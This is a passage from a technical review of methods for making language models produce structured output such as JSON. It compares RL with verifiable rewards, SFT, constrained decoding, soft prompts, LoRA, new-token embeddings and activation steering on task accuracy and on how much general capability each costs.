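The mean reward is 1.65 and the standard deviation is 0.89. Training makes the first answer much more likely and the prose answer much less likely. It also makes the broken third record slightly more likely, because its reward is above the group average. As the model improves, the average rises and the broken record falls below it. For example, if the prose answer were a second complete record, the mean would rise to about 2.28 and the broken record's advantage would fall to −0.90.

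GRPO then adjusts the trainable parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(\rho_i\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the current model divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The clipping limits how far one batch can push the model. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, raising a good answer's probability by more than 20% brings no further benefit. The KL term is the same penalty as in RLHF.

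An older algorithm, PPO, estimates the expected reward with a second network called a critic, often as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group average instead. In Hu and Wu's tests, this reduced peak memory from 22.8 to 14.2 gigabytes, which fits easily on one consumer graphics card. They also limited the computing resources needed by training only a LoRA module, for 250 steps.

### Results against SFT and larger models

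The table shows some of the recipe results. Structural accuracy is the main measure of how well the output follows the schema. Content accuracy combines word overlap with GPT-4's rating of the recipe.

| Model and method | Structural accuracy | Valid JSON | Content accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 65.4% | 72.1% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, PPO | 89.1% | 91.5% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO (RL-Struct) | 89.7% | 92.1% | 84.5% |
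| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 78.2% | 85.4% | 86.0% |
| Mistral 7B, untrained for the task | 52.3% | 83.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-3.5, untrained for the task | 45.5% | 82.1% | 88.0% |

RL beat SFT on the same model by 24 points in structural accuracy. Most of the SFT model's errors were invented fields or unclosed brackets, while the RL model mostly wrote valid records with wrong values. GRPO and PPO did about equally well, so the important change was probably the reward, not the algorithm. (The PPO result needs caution, because the paper also lists PPO with LoRA among the baselines it lacks.)

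Hu and Wu conclude that specialised RL works better than a larger model. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because none of the larger models was trained with RL for the task, and all three had better content scores than the RL-trained model.

The model learned what the checker tested. When the researchers removed the reward for required fields, 90.5% of outputs still parsed, but structural accuracy fell to 45.6%. They warn that the trained model may fail on a new schema without retraining, and they did not test its general abilities.

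### Training on thousands of schemas

To handle new schemas, Lu and colleagues trained a model on about 37,000 schemas and tested it on 3,746 others. Some tests require only a valid record. Others also require the model to follow a rule written in plain language, such as how to format a phone number, or to insert a string full of quotation marks and backslashes without breaking the JSON.

A pass-or-fail reward provides little guidance when a model almost never passes, so their checker gives partial credit for the share of the record that is correct. They add a score from a learned reward model and compare each answer with the average of the others in its group, much as GRPO does. During training, the model also writes comments explaining the structure before filling in the fields, and the checker ignores these comments. In a short trial with Llama 3.2 3B, a pass-or-fail reward raised the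 SchemaBench score from 28.5% to 31.2%. Adding partial credit gave 35.6%, and adding the comments gave 44.9%, so the comments helped more than partial credit did.

The full training runs gave these results. The models had to answer the mathematics and knowledge questions in JSON too.

| Model | SchemaBench | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5% | 95.9% | 85.6% | 71.8% | 24.1% |
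| After SFT | 60.6% | 89.5% | 63.8% | 67.0% | 52.7% |
| After RL | 79.7% | 90.9% | 88.0% | 70.7% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.5% | 81.0% | 35.4% | 62.4% | 35.7% |
| After SFT | 56.5% | 82.9% | 44.4% | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| After RL | 72.5% | 84.2% | 43.2% | 58.0% | 57.0% |

RL clearly taught the models to follow schemas better than SFT did, and both trained 8B models at least came close to GPT-4o's 61.1%. The claim that RL also preserves general ability better has weaker support. It holds for the 8B model, but the 3B model lost 4.4 points on MMLU after RL, compared with 0.9 after SFT. The 3B model was also better at calling tools after SFT, although the paper describes the RL version as superior at this.

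The 8B model's starting score on MATH-500 is also suspicious, because it is more than twice GPT-4o's 41.4%. Every answer had to be in JSON, so a model could gain points just by making fewer parsing errors. These tests are weak evidence about forgetting because they can't separate general ability from the ability to follow the format.

Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a harder task, extracting records from messy documents. They work for a company that makes quality-management software for drug manufacturing, where a missing field can make a record unusable. They used reinforcement learning (GRPO) on 20,000 synthetic examples, then SFT on 10,000 more. The RL stage took about 20 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

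Their main reward averages the share of fields whose values exactly match the correct record and the ratio of the shorter record's length to the longer one's. This is easy to exploit, because a record of the right length with every value wrong still scores 0.5.

On 6,500 test documents, the trained model got an average of 62.4% of the fields right, compared with 42.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 41.4% for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Only the small model had trained on this kind of extraction, so the result mostly shows the value of task-specific training. It still got more than a third of the fields wrong, which is far too many for drug manufacturing records. Agarwal and colleagues do not report how the model did before the SFT stage, so we can't tell how much each stage contributed. They also did not test the model's general ability.

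### How RLHF changes the form of answers

None of these methods needs human preferences, because a program can check whether a record fits a schema. RLHF can still help with explicit format requests, and Agarwal and colleagues credit it with much of ChatGPT's ability to follow instructions such as "output as JSON". But it also changes the format of answers when the user hasn't asked for a particular one, because the reward model learns what raters tend to like.

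*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models were all strongly biased towards lists, links, bold text and emojis. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes reward models that favour bulleted lists even when ordinary prose would suit the question better. A small share of skewed training pairs is enough to create such a bias. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), researchers added pairs in which a response in bold beat the identical plain response (0.7% of the training pairs) or a list beat the same content without one (1.4%). The resulting reward model preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%.

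RLHF can then amplify a small bias. The RLHF objective has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model uses a list in 20% of its answers, and the reward model gives lists an extra 0.2 points. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of a list rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, so lists appear in 65% of answers. Extra headings or a friendly introduction may be welcome in a chat, but they would break a program that expects only JSON.

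Researchers are still working on correcting biases in reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures the biases by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. But correcting one bias may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that training pressure then moves to other features that correlate with quality.

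Checkers can have a similar problem when they check more than strict syntax. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment that used GRPO with a checklist as the reward. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers satisfied more of them, so the answers got longer. A JSON validator doesn't reward length in this way, but it also can't judge whether an explanation is well organised. *FMBench* (2026) describes the remaining difficulty as designing rewards that a program can verify but that are flexible enough for many formats.

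None of the studies covered here tests a latent plug-in against RLHF on output structure, so DiffLM's claim about RLHF remains untested.

### Constrained decoding as the baseline

If valid syntax is the only requirement, constrained decoding (the token masking described at the start) can provide it without training. A library such as Outlines converts the schema into a table of allowed next tokens, and an operator can switch schemas by switching tables. In Hu and Wu's recipe test, Qwen3-4B produced valid JSON 100% of the time with Outlines, compared with 92.1% after RL. Its content accuracy with Outlines was 79.5%, five points below the RL model's, because masking doesn't teach the model anything about recipes.

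Hu and Wu also found that Outlines reduced generation speed from about 90 tokens per second to 15. The size of the slowdown probably depends on the software, since Agarwal and colleagues describe the usual delay as slight.

A bigger dispute is whether masking makes answers worse. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions it cannot. Let $Y^*$ be the correct answer and $Z_t$ the share of probability that the model puts on allowed tokens at step $t$ of that answer. Masking divides each token's probability by $Z_t$, so

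$$P_{\text{masked}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \;\ge\; P(Y^*)$$

Suppose the model would write the correct record 40% of the time, and at each of two points in that record it puts 10% of its probability on forbidden tokens. Masking those tokens raises the chance of a correct record to $0.40/0.81$, or 49%. The proof requires that the grammar allow the correct answer and that any reasoning before the answer stay the same.

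Masking can still do worse than discarding invalid outputs, because it checks only one token ahead. Suppose a model starts 90% of its records with token A and 10% with token B. Records that start with A are valid only 1% of the time, while those that start with B are always valid. If we sampled many records and kept the valid ones, about 92% would start with B. With masking, 90% still start with A, and the mask forces them into valid endings to which the model assigns low probability. If the correct record starts with B, masking hasn't made it less likely, so the proof holds, but the user gets many more valid wrong answers.

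*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of masking and of asking for a format separately. It tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic problems, first without asking for a format and then asking for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the models.

| Model | Accuracy with no format | Format request only | Request and masking |
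|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |

For the open models, most of the loss came from the written request for a format. In a matched comparison, the request lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points and masking lowered them by another 1.6. The newer closed models lost nothing when asked for a format. With masking, GPT-5.4 nano did badly on XML, Markdown and LaTeX, but not on JSON. JSON was the only format the researchers could test with masking on Claude and Grok.

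Much of the harm seems to come from reasoning and formatting at the same time. Qwen3-32B's writing quality fell by 6.8 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX, but by only 0.5 points when it wrote freely and then converted the text. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that the harm is greatest for small models, because they need room to write out intermediate steps and a strict schema may leave none. The output can then match the schema and still be wrong.

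Leaving space for reasoning inside the schema can improve accuracy. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, had models sort 48 short messages into four categories and return the label in JSON. Adding a required reasoning field before the label raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 77.1% to 97.9% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 53.8% to 77.5%. The order matters because a model that has to give the label first can't use reasoning it writes afterwards.

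Nguyen and colleagues tested masking where it should work best. One model reasoned freely about a word puzzle, and a second extracted the answer from that reasoning, with or without masking. Masking raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points for all six models in this comparison. Some of that gain came from rules about which answers are plausible, not just rules about format. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Masking a final answer is usually safe, but forcing the reasoning itself into a schema can hurt performance, especially in small open models.

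### Reinforcement learning with the weights frozen

Two methods from 2026 use reinforcement learning to train plug-in vectors, though both reward correct answers and neither rewards a format.

*INTACT* (Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder with 107 million parameters and leaves the language model frozen. The encoder takes the model's hidden states for a question and produces 16 vectors, in four blocks of four. These vectors go after the question, and the model then writes its reasoning and answer as usual.

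Training has two stages. In the first, each block learns to replace one written step of a solution, so that the frozen model continues as if that step were in the text. A KL penalty also keeps the model's behaviour close to what it would be without the vectors. Without this penalty, Qwen2.5-3B's score on school mathematics fell from 77.6% to 42.9%. In the second stage, the model samples a group of answers, a program marks each one right or wrong, and a GRPO-style update changes only the encoder.

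On the same mathematics test, Llama 3.2 3B improved from 75.8% to 79.3% with the encoder. SFT on the same training problems gave 71.5%, but SFT on a different set with fuller solutions gave 82.9%, so the choice of data mattered more than whether the weights were frozen. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 72.3% to 83.6% with the encoder, and part of this gain was in form. The frozen model often kept writing after it had answered, averaging 754 tokens, compared with 182 with the encoder. Giving the frozen model its normal chat format, with no other change, raised its score to 78.4%.

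Tire and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from DiffLM, between vectors that depend on the input and an ordinary soft prompt that is always the same. They trained both on a mixture of mathematics, science and code:

| Llama 3.2 3B | Mathematics | Science | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vectors | 68.8% | 57.4% | 42.6% |
| Same 16 vectors for every question | 70.9% | 64.6% | 48.5% |
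| Vectors computed from each question | 71.1% | 73.6% | 61.6% |

The constant vectors captured nearly all of the gain in mathematics but less than half of it in the other subjects. A constant soft prompt might likewise be enough for the fixed parts of a schema.

Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, train soft prompts directly. Their method, IMAX, turns each piece of written advice, such as to introduce variables or to split a problem into cases, into vectors that RL can adjust. A small classifier predicts which soft prompt produced an answer, and the reward includes a bonus when the prediction is correct, which stops the prompts from all becoming the same. Training changes only the soft prompts and the classifier's final layer.

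They compared this with GRPO applied to all the weights and included IFEval, which tests how well a model follows checkable instructions about format and length. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on mathematics problems.

| Method | What training changes | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Nothing | 33.7% | 27.3% |
| Written advice, untrained | Nothing | 33.6% | 30.9% |
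| GRPO on soft prompts | Soft prompts | 40.2% | 33.6% |
| IMAX | Soft prompts and classifier layer | 41.0% | 30.6% |
| GRPO on the model | All weights | 65.3% | 31.2% |

Training all the weights worked far better for mathematics than training soft prompts, but the two methods scored about the same on IFEval. The untrained advice accounts for much of the IFEval improvement. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing a plug-in with reinforcement learning on output structure, but it measures structure only as a side effect of learning mathematics.

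Xu and colleagues also trained a single soft prompt for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It scored 28.5% on MATH-500 and 35.8% on IFEval when trained by imitation, and 40.3% and 39.1% when trained with reinforcement learning. RL's advantage over SFT on schemas might therefore carry over to plug-ins if a JSON validator replaced the mathematics checker. The frozen model would have to produce a valid record occasionally, since a group in which every answer scores zero gives no training signal. Partial credit, as in SchemaBench, would reduce this problem.

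## What training the weights costs in general capability

Zhou and colleagues reject SFT and RLHF partly because retraining might weaken a model's general abilities, but they barely tested this. The studies of schema training don't settle this either, because Lu and colleagues made their models answer even general knowledge questions in JSON. A better test is to train the same model on a narrow task, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning, and then test both versions on unrelated tasks.

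In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. For RL they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and left out the usual KL penalty for moving away from the original model. They then measured general ability on six public benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, programming and, through IFEval, the ability to follow checkable instructions about format.

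More aggressive training usually improves a model more on the new task but also does more damage to its general capability, so comparing one SFT run with one RL run would prove little. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different learning rates and other settings, then compared each method's best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and scores on general benchmarks. With RL, the benchmark scores stayed almost level as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT, they fell for all three of the new tasks studied. They fell most steeply when the new task was mathematics, for which the SFT examples came from DeepSeek R1. R1 writes very long reasoning, so the models trained on its examples may have had to learn an unfamiliar style as well as the mathematics.

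Tool use is the task closest to structured output. The model writes a call to another program, and the researchers matched the text of that call against the correct one. SFT preserved some general ability while tool accuracy stayed modest, but general benchmark scores dropped quickly as tool accuracy approached its highest levels. A developer who needs nearly every record to be valid would need accuracy in that range.

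The researchers acknowledge that some of the loss may only reflect benchmark scorers missing correct answers in an unfamiliar format. To check, they ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through SFT and RL models that were about equally good at the new task, and compared the internal representations with the original model's. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. SFT had evidently changed more than the format of the answers, though a change in representations does not necessarily mean the model lost an ability.

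### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best they found was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

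Measuring this requires only prompts from the new task, so a developer could track it while training a model on a schema, without knowing in advance which other abilities were at risk.

Most of the evidence comes from a toy task, because testing the idea properly takes hundreds of training runs. A small network first learned to recognise items of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The researchers then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

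The researchers also used the toy task to test whether SFT itself causes the forgetting. In one version, the SFT labels were 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. These labels were correct but arbitrary, and training on them forced the network to stop spreading its answers over all five correct digits. In another version, the researchers calculated, for each picture, the label probabilities closest to the network's own that always gave a correct answer. SFT on labels drawn from those probabilities caused less forgetting than RL did.

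So SFT can cause little forgetting if the examples are well chosen. Nobody can calculate the ideal examples for a language model this way, because it has too many possible answers. But in the toy network, SFT on the RL version's outputs caused no more forgetting than RL did.

### Why a model's own outputs keep the change small

Suppose a developer wants JSON, and a prompt has two correct answers, a compact record and the same record with indentation. The original model writes prose 50% of the time, the compact record 40% and the indented one 10%. The table shows the ideal result of two kinds of training.

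| Output | Original model | RL that rewards valid JSON | SFT on indented examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Compact record | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| Indented record | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

RL trains the model on its own samples. Out of 100 samples, about 40 are compact records and 10 are indented ones, and all 50 earn the same reward. Because the reward doesn't favor either layout, the ratio between them stays at four to one. SFT raises the probability of whatever is in the examples, which here use the indented layout that the model rarely produced. If the developer had mixed compact and indented examples four to one, SFT would have had the same target as RL.

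Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, when the reward is 0 or 1, keeping only the correct samples gives the distribution closest to the original among those that are always correct. They also prove that RL converges to the closest solution under idealised conditions, which real neural networks don't exactly meet. The proofs and the table use the KL divergence from the new model to the old one, but their best predictor of forgetting is the divergence from the old model to the new one. In the toy task, the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well.

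RL also differs from SFT in lowering the probability of wrong answers. To find out which difference matters, the researchers tried two intermediate methods on the chemistry questions. One sampled answers from the model and trained it only on the correct ones, and its trade-off resembled GRPO's. The other trained the model with both right and wrong answers that it had not written, and its trade-off resembled SFT's. Sampling from the current model, rather than lowering the probability of wrong answers, therefore seems to limit forgetting.

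### A second comparison

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) is an independent comparison of SFT and GRPO on Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One of its three training tasks was following checkable instructions like those in IFEval, which is close to controlling output structure. The others were MMLU's general knowledge questions and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The SFT training data were correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the gain on the training task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

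| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

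GRPO clearly forgot less than SFT. But on instructions, SFT learned about 7 points more in both models, so part of its extra forgetting may come from learning more. The other tasks include two safety tests, and a model can get worse at refusing harmful requests without becoming less capable.

Their results fit the KL explanation less well. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. A straight line with that correlation explains about 27% of the variation, compared with 71% for the curve that Shenfeld and colleagues fitted to their own language models. Combining tasks may account for part of the gap. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, SFT produced a KL divergence of 61 on instructions and 1,255 on Countdown, yet scores elsewhere fell by similar amounts, 26 and 24 points. No single line can fit both tasks, but KL divergence might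 still predict forgetting within each.

Chen and colleagues found that SFT caused heavy forgetting even when they trained on the original model's own correct answers. The small Llama model lost 34.6 points outside MMLU after learning MMLU this way, compared with 28.9 with the larger model's answers and 0.3 with GRPO. This result is harder to explain, because the argument from the JSON example implies that a model's own answers should be nearly ideal training data. The KL divergence was also about ten times that of GRPO, so training had pushed the model well past the nearby target. One possible reason is that the model saw the same few answers to each prompt twice, and learned those particular texts instead of the distribution they came from. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but also the gain.

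SFT on answers the model generated afresh at the start of each pass over the data matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. It also needs much less sampling than RL. To teach a schema this way, a developer could sample records from the model, train it on the valid ones and repeat. As with RL, the model must already produce some valid records.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the KL penalty preserves general capability. Removing it from GRPO made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Of the cases they tested, that one is closest to format control, so developers have some reason to keep the penalty.

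A model trained with RL may also forget more when the new behaviour is unfamiliar. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues represented an old skill and a new one as separate peaks in a probability distribution. RL moved the new peak to its target and left the old one largely intact, but as they set the target further away, RL began to damage the old peak. If language models behave similarly, RL on ordinary JSON should reduce general capability only a little, while RL on a private notation the model has never used might reduce it more.

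### The alignment tax

The claim that RLHF weakens a model goes back to the "alignment tax" that Ouyang and colleagues reported for InstructGPT in 2022. The closest current counterpart is the set of instruction-following runs by Chen and colleagues, which use the same form of objective, a reward minus a KL penalty, on much newer models. In those runs, general capability fell by 3.4 points for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen.

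These models also kept their quality as chat assistants. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to open-ended requests with those of GPT-4, the original Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons. It won 43.1% after RL on instructions and 23.5% after SFT on them. After SFT on Countdown it won none, which suggests that the model was treating ordinary requests like number puzzles. If so, the low score would reflect the form of its answers as much as a lack of knowledge.

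However, a program supplied the reward in these runs, and there are reasons to expect RLHF to reduce general capability more. A success reward gives all correct answers the same score, so training stops changing a model once it always succeeds. A reward model can give every answer a different score, so training keeps pushing the model towards the highest-scoring style, such as answers full of lists. The proof that RL finds the closest solution doesn't cover these graded rewards. RLHF also usually begins with SFT on demonstrations that the model did not write, so some of the lost capability might come from that stage.

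Neither study used RLHF, so neither directly updates the InstructGPT result. But they show that DiffLM's claim is too broad. SFT on another model's answers can seriously damage general capability, while RL with a checker did very little damage in most of these tests.

### How far LoRA reduces forgetting

Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) review earlier comparisons in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* and report that LoRA often forgets less than full fine-tuning, though not always. We might expect this because LoRA trains far fewer parameters. It also tends to learn less of the new task.

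To reduce forgetting further, they add a penalty to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-\mu_i)^2$$

Here $w_i$ is a LoRA weight, $\mu_i$ is its starting value and $F_i$ estimates how sensitive the model's earlier abilities are to that weight. The penalty discourages changes to sensitive weights and leaves the others freer to change, while $\lambda$ sets the balance between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. Estimating $F_i$ requires only a small sample of data similar to the model's original training data. The method improved this trade-off for a Llama model trained on mathematics.

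In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (October 2026), Li, Lu and Liu compared LoRA with five related methods that also train few parameters, tuning the learning rate separately for each method and repeating each run three times. LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings, including six of the eight that involved language models. The other four settings involved an image generator. The comparison doesn't include full fine-tuning, so it shows only that the newer alternatives rarely cause less forgetting than LoRA.

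Li and colleagues trained the language models on 20,000 examples of mathematics or programming and measured forgetting as the rise in loss per token on 200 Wikipedia articles. For Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA, the rise ranged from 0.011 after programming to 0.049 after the largest mathematics run. A rise of 0.049 increases perplexity by about 5%. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the strongest components of the original weights, raised the loss by 0.043 after programming, about four times as much as LoRA.

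The learning rate can matter more than the choice of method. The researchers picked it by accuracy on mathematics alone, which gave these results for LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B:

| LoRA rank | Learning rate | Mathematics accuracy | Rise in loss on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.001 | 83.07% | 0.0237 |
| 14 | 0.00001 | 83.22% | 0.0020 |
| 28 | 0.00003 | 83.65% | 0.0038 |

The smallest module showed twelve times as much forgetting as the middle one and was no better at mathematics. A developer who tested only the new task would not see the extra forgetting.

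Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, report a much larger rise in loss. They taught seven language models 100 invented words, using 1,000 sentences. LoRA raised the loss on Wikipedia text more than full fine-tuning did in four of the seven. In Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA raised it from 2.42 to 10.78. Guessing at random among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11.8. Li and colleagues applied LoRA to the same model and saw a rise of at most 0.049.

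Repeated training on the same data is a likely cause of the difference. Li and colleagues made a single pass over their data, while Pethkar and colleagues describe 100 passes in a closely related run. DiffLM's fine-tuned baseline was trained for 200 passes over its table. Even if it did suffer catastrophic forgetting, as Zhou and colleagues suspected, that would be weak evidence about SFT with fewer passes and a carefully chosen learning rate.

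### Training only the embeddings of new tokens

Pethkar and colleagues were mainly testing a way to avoid forgetting altogether. They added each invented word to the vocabulary as a new token and trained only the numbers for those tokens. On all seven models, the loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.00. Six of the models also learned the new words better this way than with full fine-tuning, LoRA or a soft prompt.

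In a smaller experiment, researchers used 1,000 examples to train Llama 3.2 3B to treat an unused token as a multiplication sign. Full fine-tuning gave 77.2% accuracy on the new operator, but accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 100% to 0%. In 76.2% of the addition problems, the model multiplied the two numbers. Training only the token's embedding (3,072 numbers) gave 81.4% accuracy on the new operator and left addition at 100%.

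The new tokens have almost no effect on text that doesn't contain them. The model never looks up their embeddings when processing such text, and every other weight is unchanged, so the hidden states and the scores of all the old tokens stay the same.

The output side leaves one small opening. Each new token also has a trained row in the matrix that produces the scores, so it competes to be the next token. If the new tokens together receive a probability of $\varepsilon$, the probability of every old token $v$ becomes

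$$P'(v\mid x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(v\mid x)$$

If the new tokens take a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability, the ratios between the old tokens' probabilities don't change, and the loss rises by $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$. A rise that rounds to 0.00 means the new tokens took less than about 0.5% of the probability on average.

This protection depends on the new tokens not appearing in ordinary text. When Pethkar and colleagues added Spanish, German or Arabic vocabulary, the loss on English text stayed almost constant or fell slightly, by up to 0.15. Under the formula the loss cannot fall, so some of the English text probably contained the new tokens. Similarly, a schema developer who turned an existing word such as "age" into a new token would affect every text that used the word.

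To control output structure, one could add a token that means "answer as a hospital record" and train only its embedding. It would work like a single-vector soft prompt with a name in the vocabulary. None of these experiments taught a format, so it is unclear whether one vector could encode a schema. The guarantee also ends once the token appears, because all later tokens can attend to it. The soft prompts in the same study, while attached, raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 0.01 to 2.19.

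## What steering a frozen model costs in general capability

Removing a plug-in module returns a frozen model to normal, but the model can perform much worse while the module is on. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) steered a frozen Llama 3.1 8B towards behaviours such as seeking power by adding vectors to the queries in its attention layers. Its average score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 75.2% to 22.5%. They had set the steering strength to maximise the target behaviours, so this drop is probably close to a worst case.

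A temporary loss of mathematical ability would do little harm while DiffLM generates census records, because Mistral isn't being used for anything else at the time. The same loss would be unacceptable in an assistant that has to solve a problem and present the answer in a required form.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering in one test

The broadest comparison is SteerScope, a set of tests that Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They ran 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. Nineteen change the hidden states of a frozen model, and the other four are LoRA, SFT and two kinds of prompt.

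The targets are 500 concepts that the model must include in its answers to ordinary requests. For each concept, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 72 pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without, and most methods trained on these pairs.

One of SteerScope's 15 metrics measures how clearly the concept appears. GPT-4o-mini scores each answer 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly there and 2 if it is clear. Eleven metrics measure side effects. Two of these, relevance to the instruction and fluency, use the same scale. The other nine cover general knowledge, language understanding, easy mathematics, truthfulness, social bias, safety and the ability to follow checkable instructions (IFEval). The last three metrics measure transfer to other languages and dependence on training data.

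To get one number for side effects, the researchers divide each loss by the range of its metric and take the average:

$$\text{side effect} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{\text{score}_j(\text{unsteered}) - \text{score}_j(\text{steered})}{\text{range}_j}$$

The sign is reversed for metrics where a lower score is better. If relevance fell by 0.44 on its two-point scale and nothing else changed, the average would be only 0.02, so 0.1 means substantial damage.

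Most steering methods ran at 14 strengths, typically from 0.2 to 5, while prompting, LoRA and SFT each ran at a single strength. On both models, every steering method that beat the better prompt on concept expression also had larger average side effects. For example, the all-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's vectors, whose strength varies by token, raised concept expression by 1.30 points on the larger model, with an average side effect of 0.12.

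The result doesn't depend much on giving every metric equal weight. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and in over 99.8% of them no method beat prompting on both counts. When the weightings concentrated on a few metrics, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. An operator who cares about only one or two abilities is therefore somewhat more likely to find a method that beats prompting.

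The table shows some of the smaller model's results on English requests, as changes from the unsteered model's scores on the 0-to-2 scale.

| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by DeepSeek | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
| SFT | 1.173 | 0.685 | 0.096 |
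| LoReFT | 1.207 | 0.420 | 0.038 |
| Vectors with varying strength, all layers | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| Averaged difference, one layer | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

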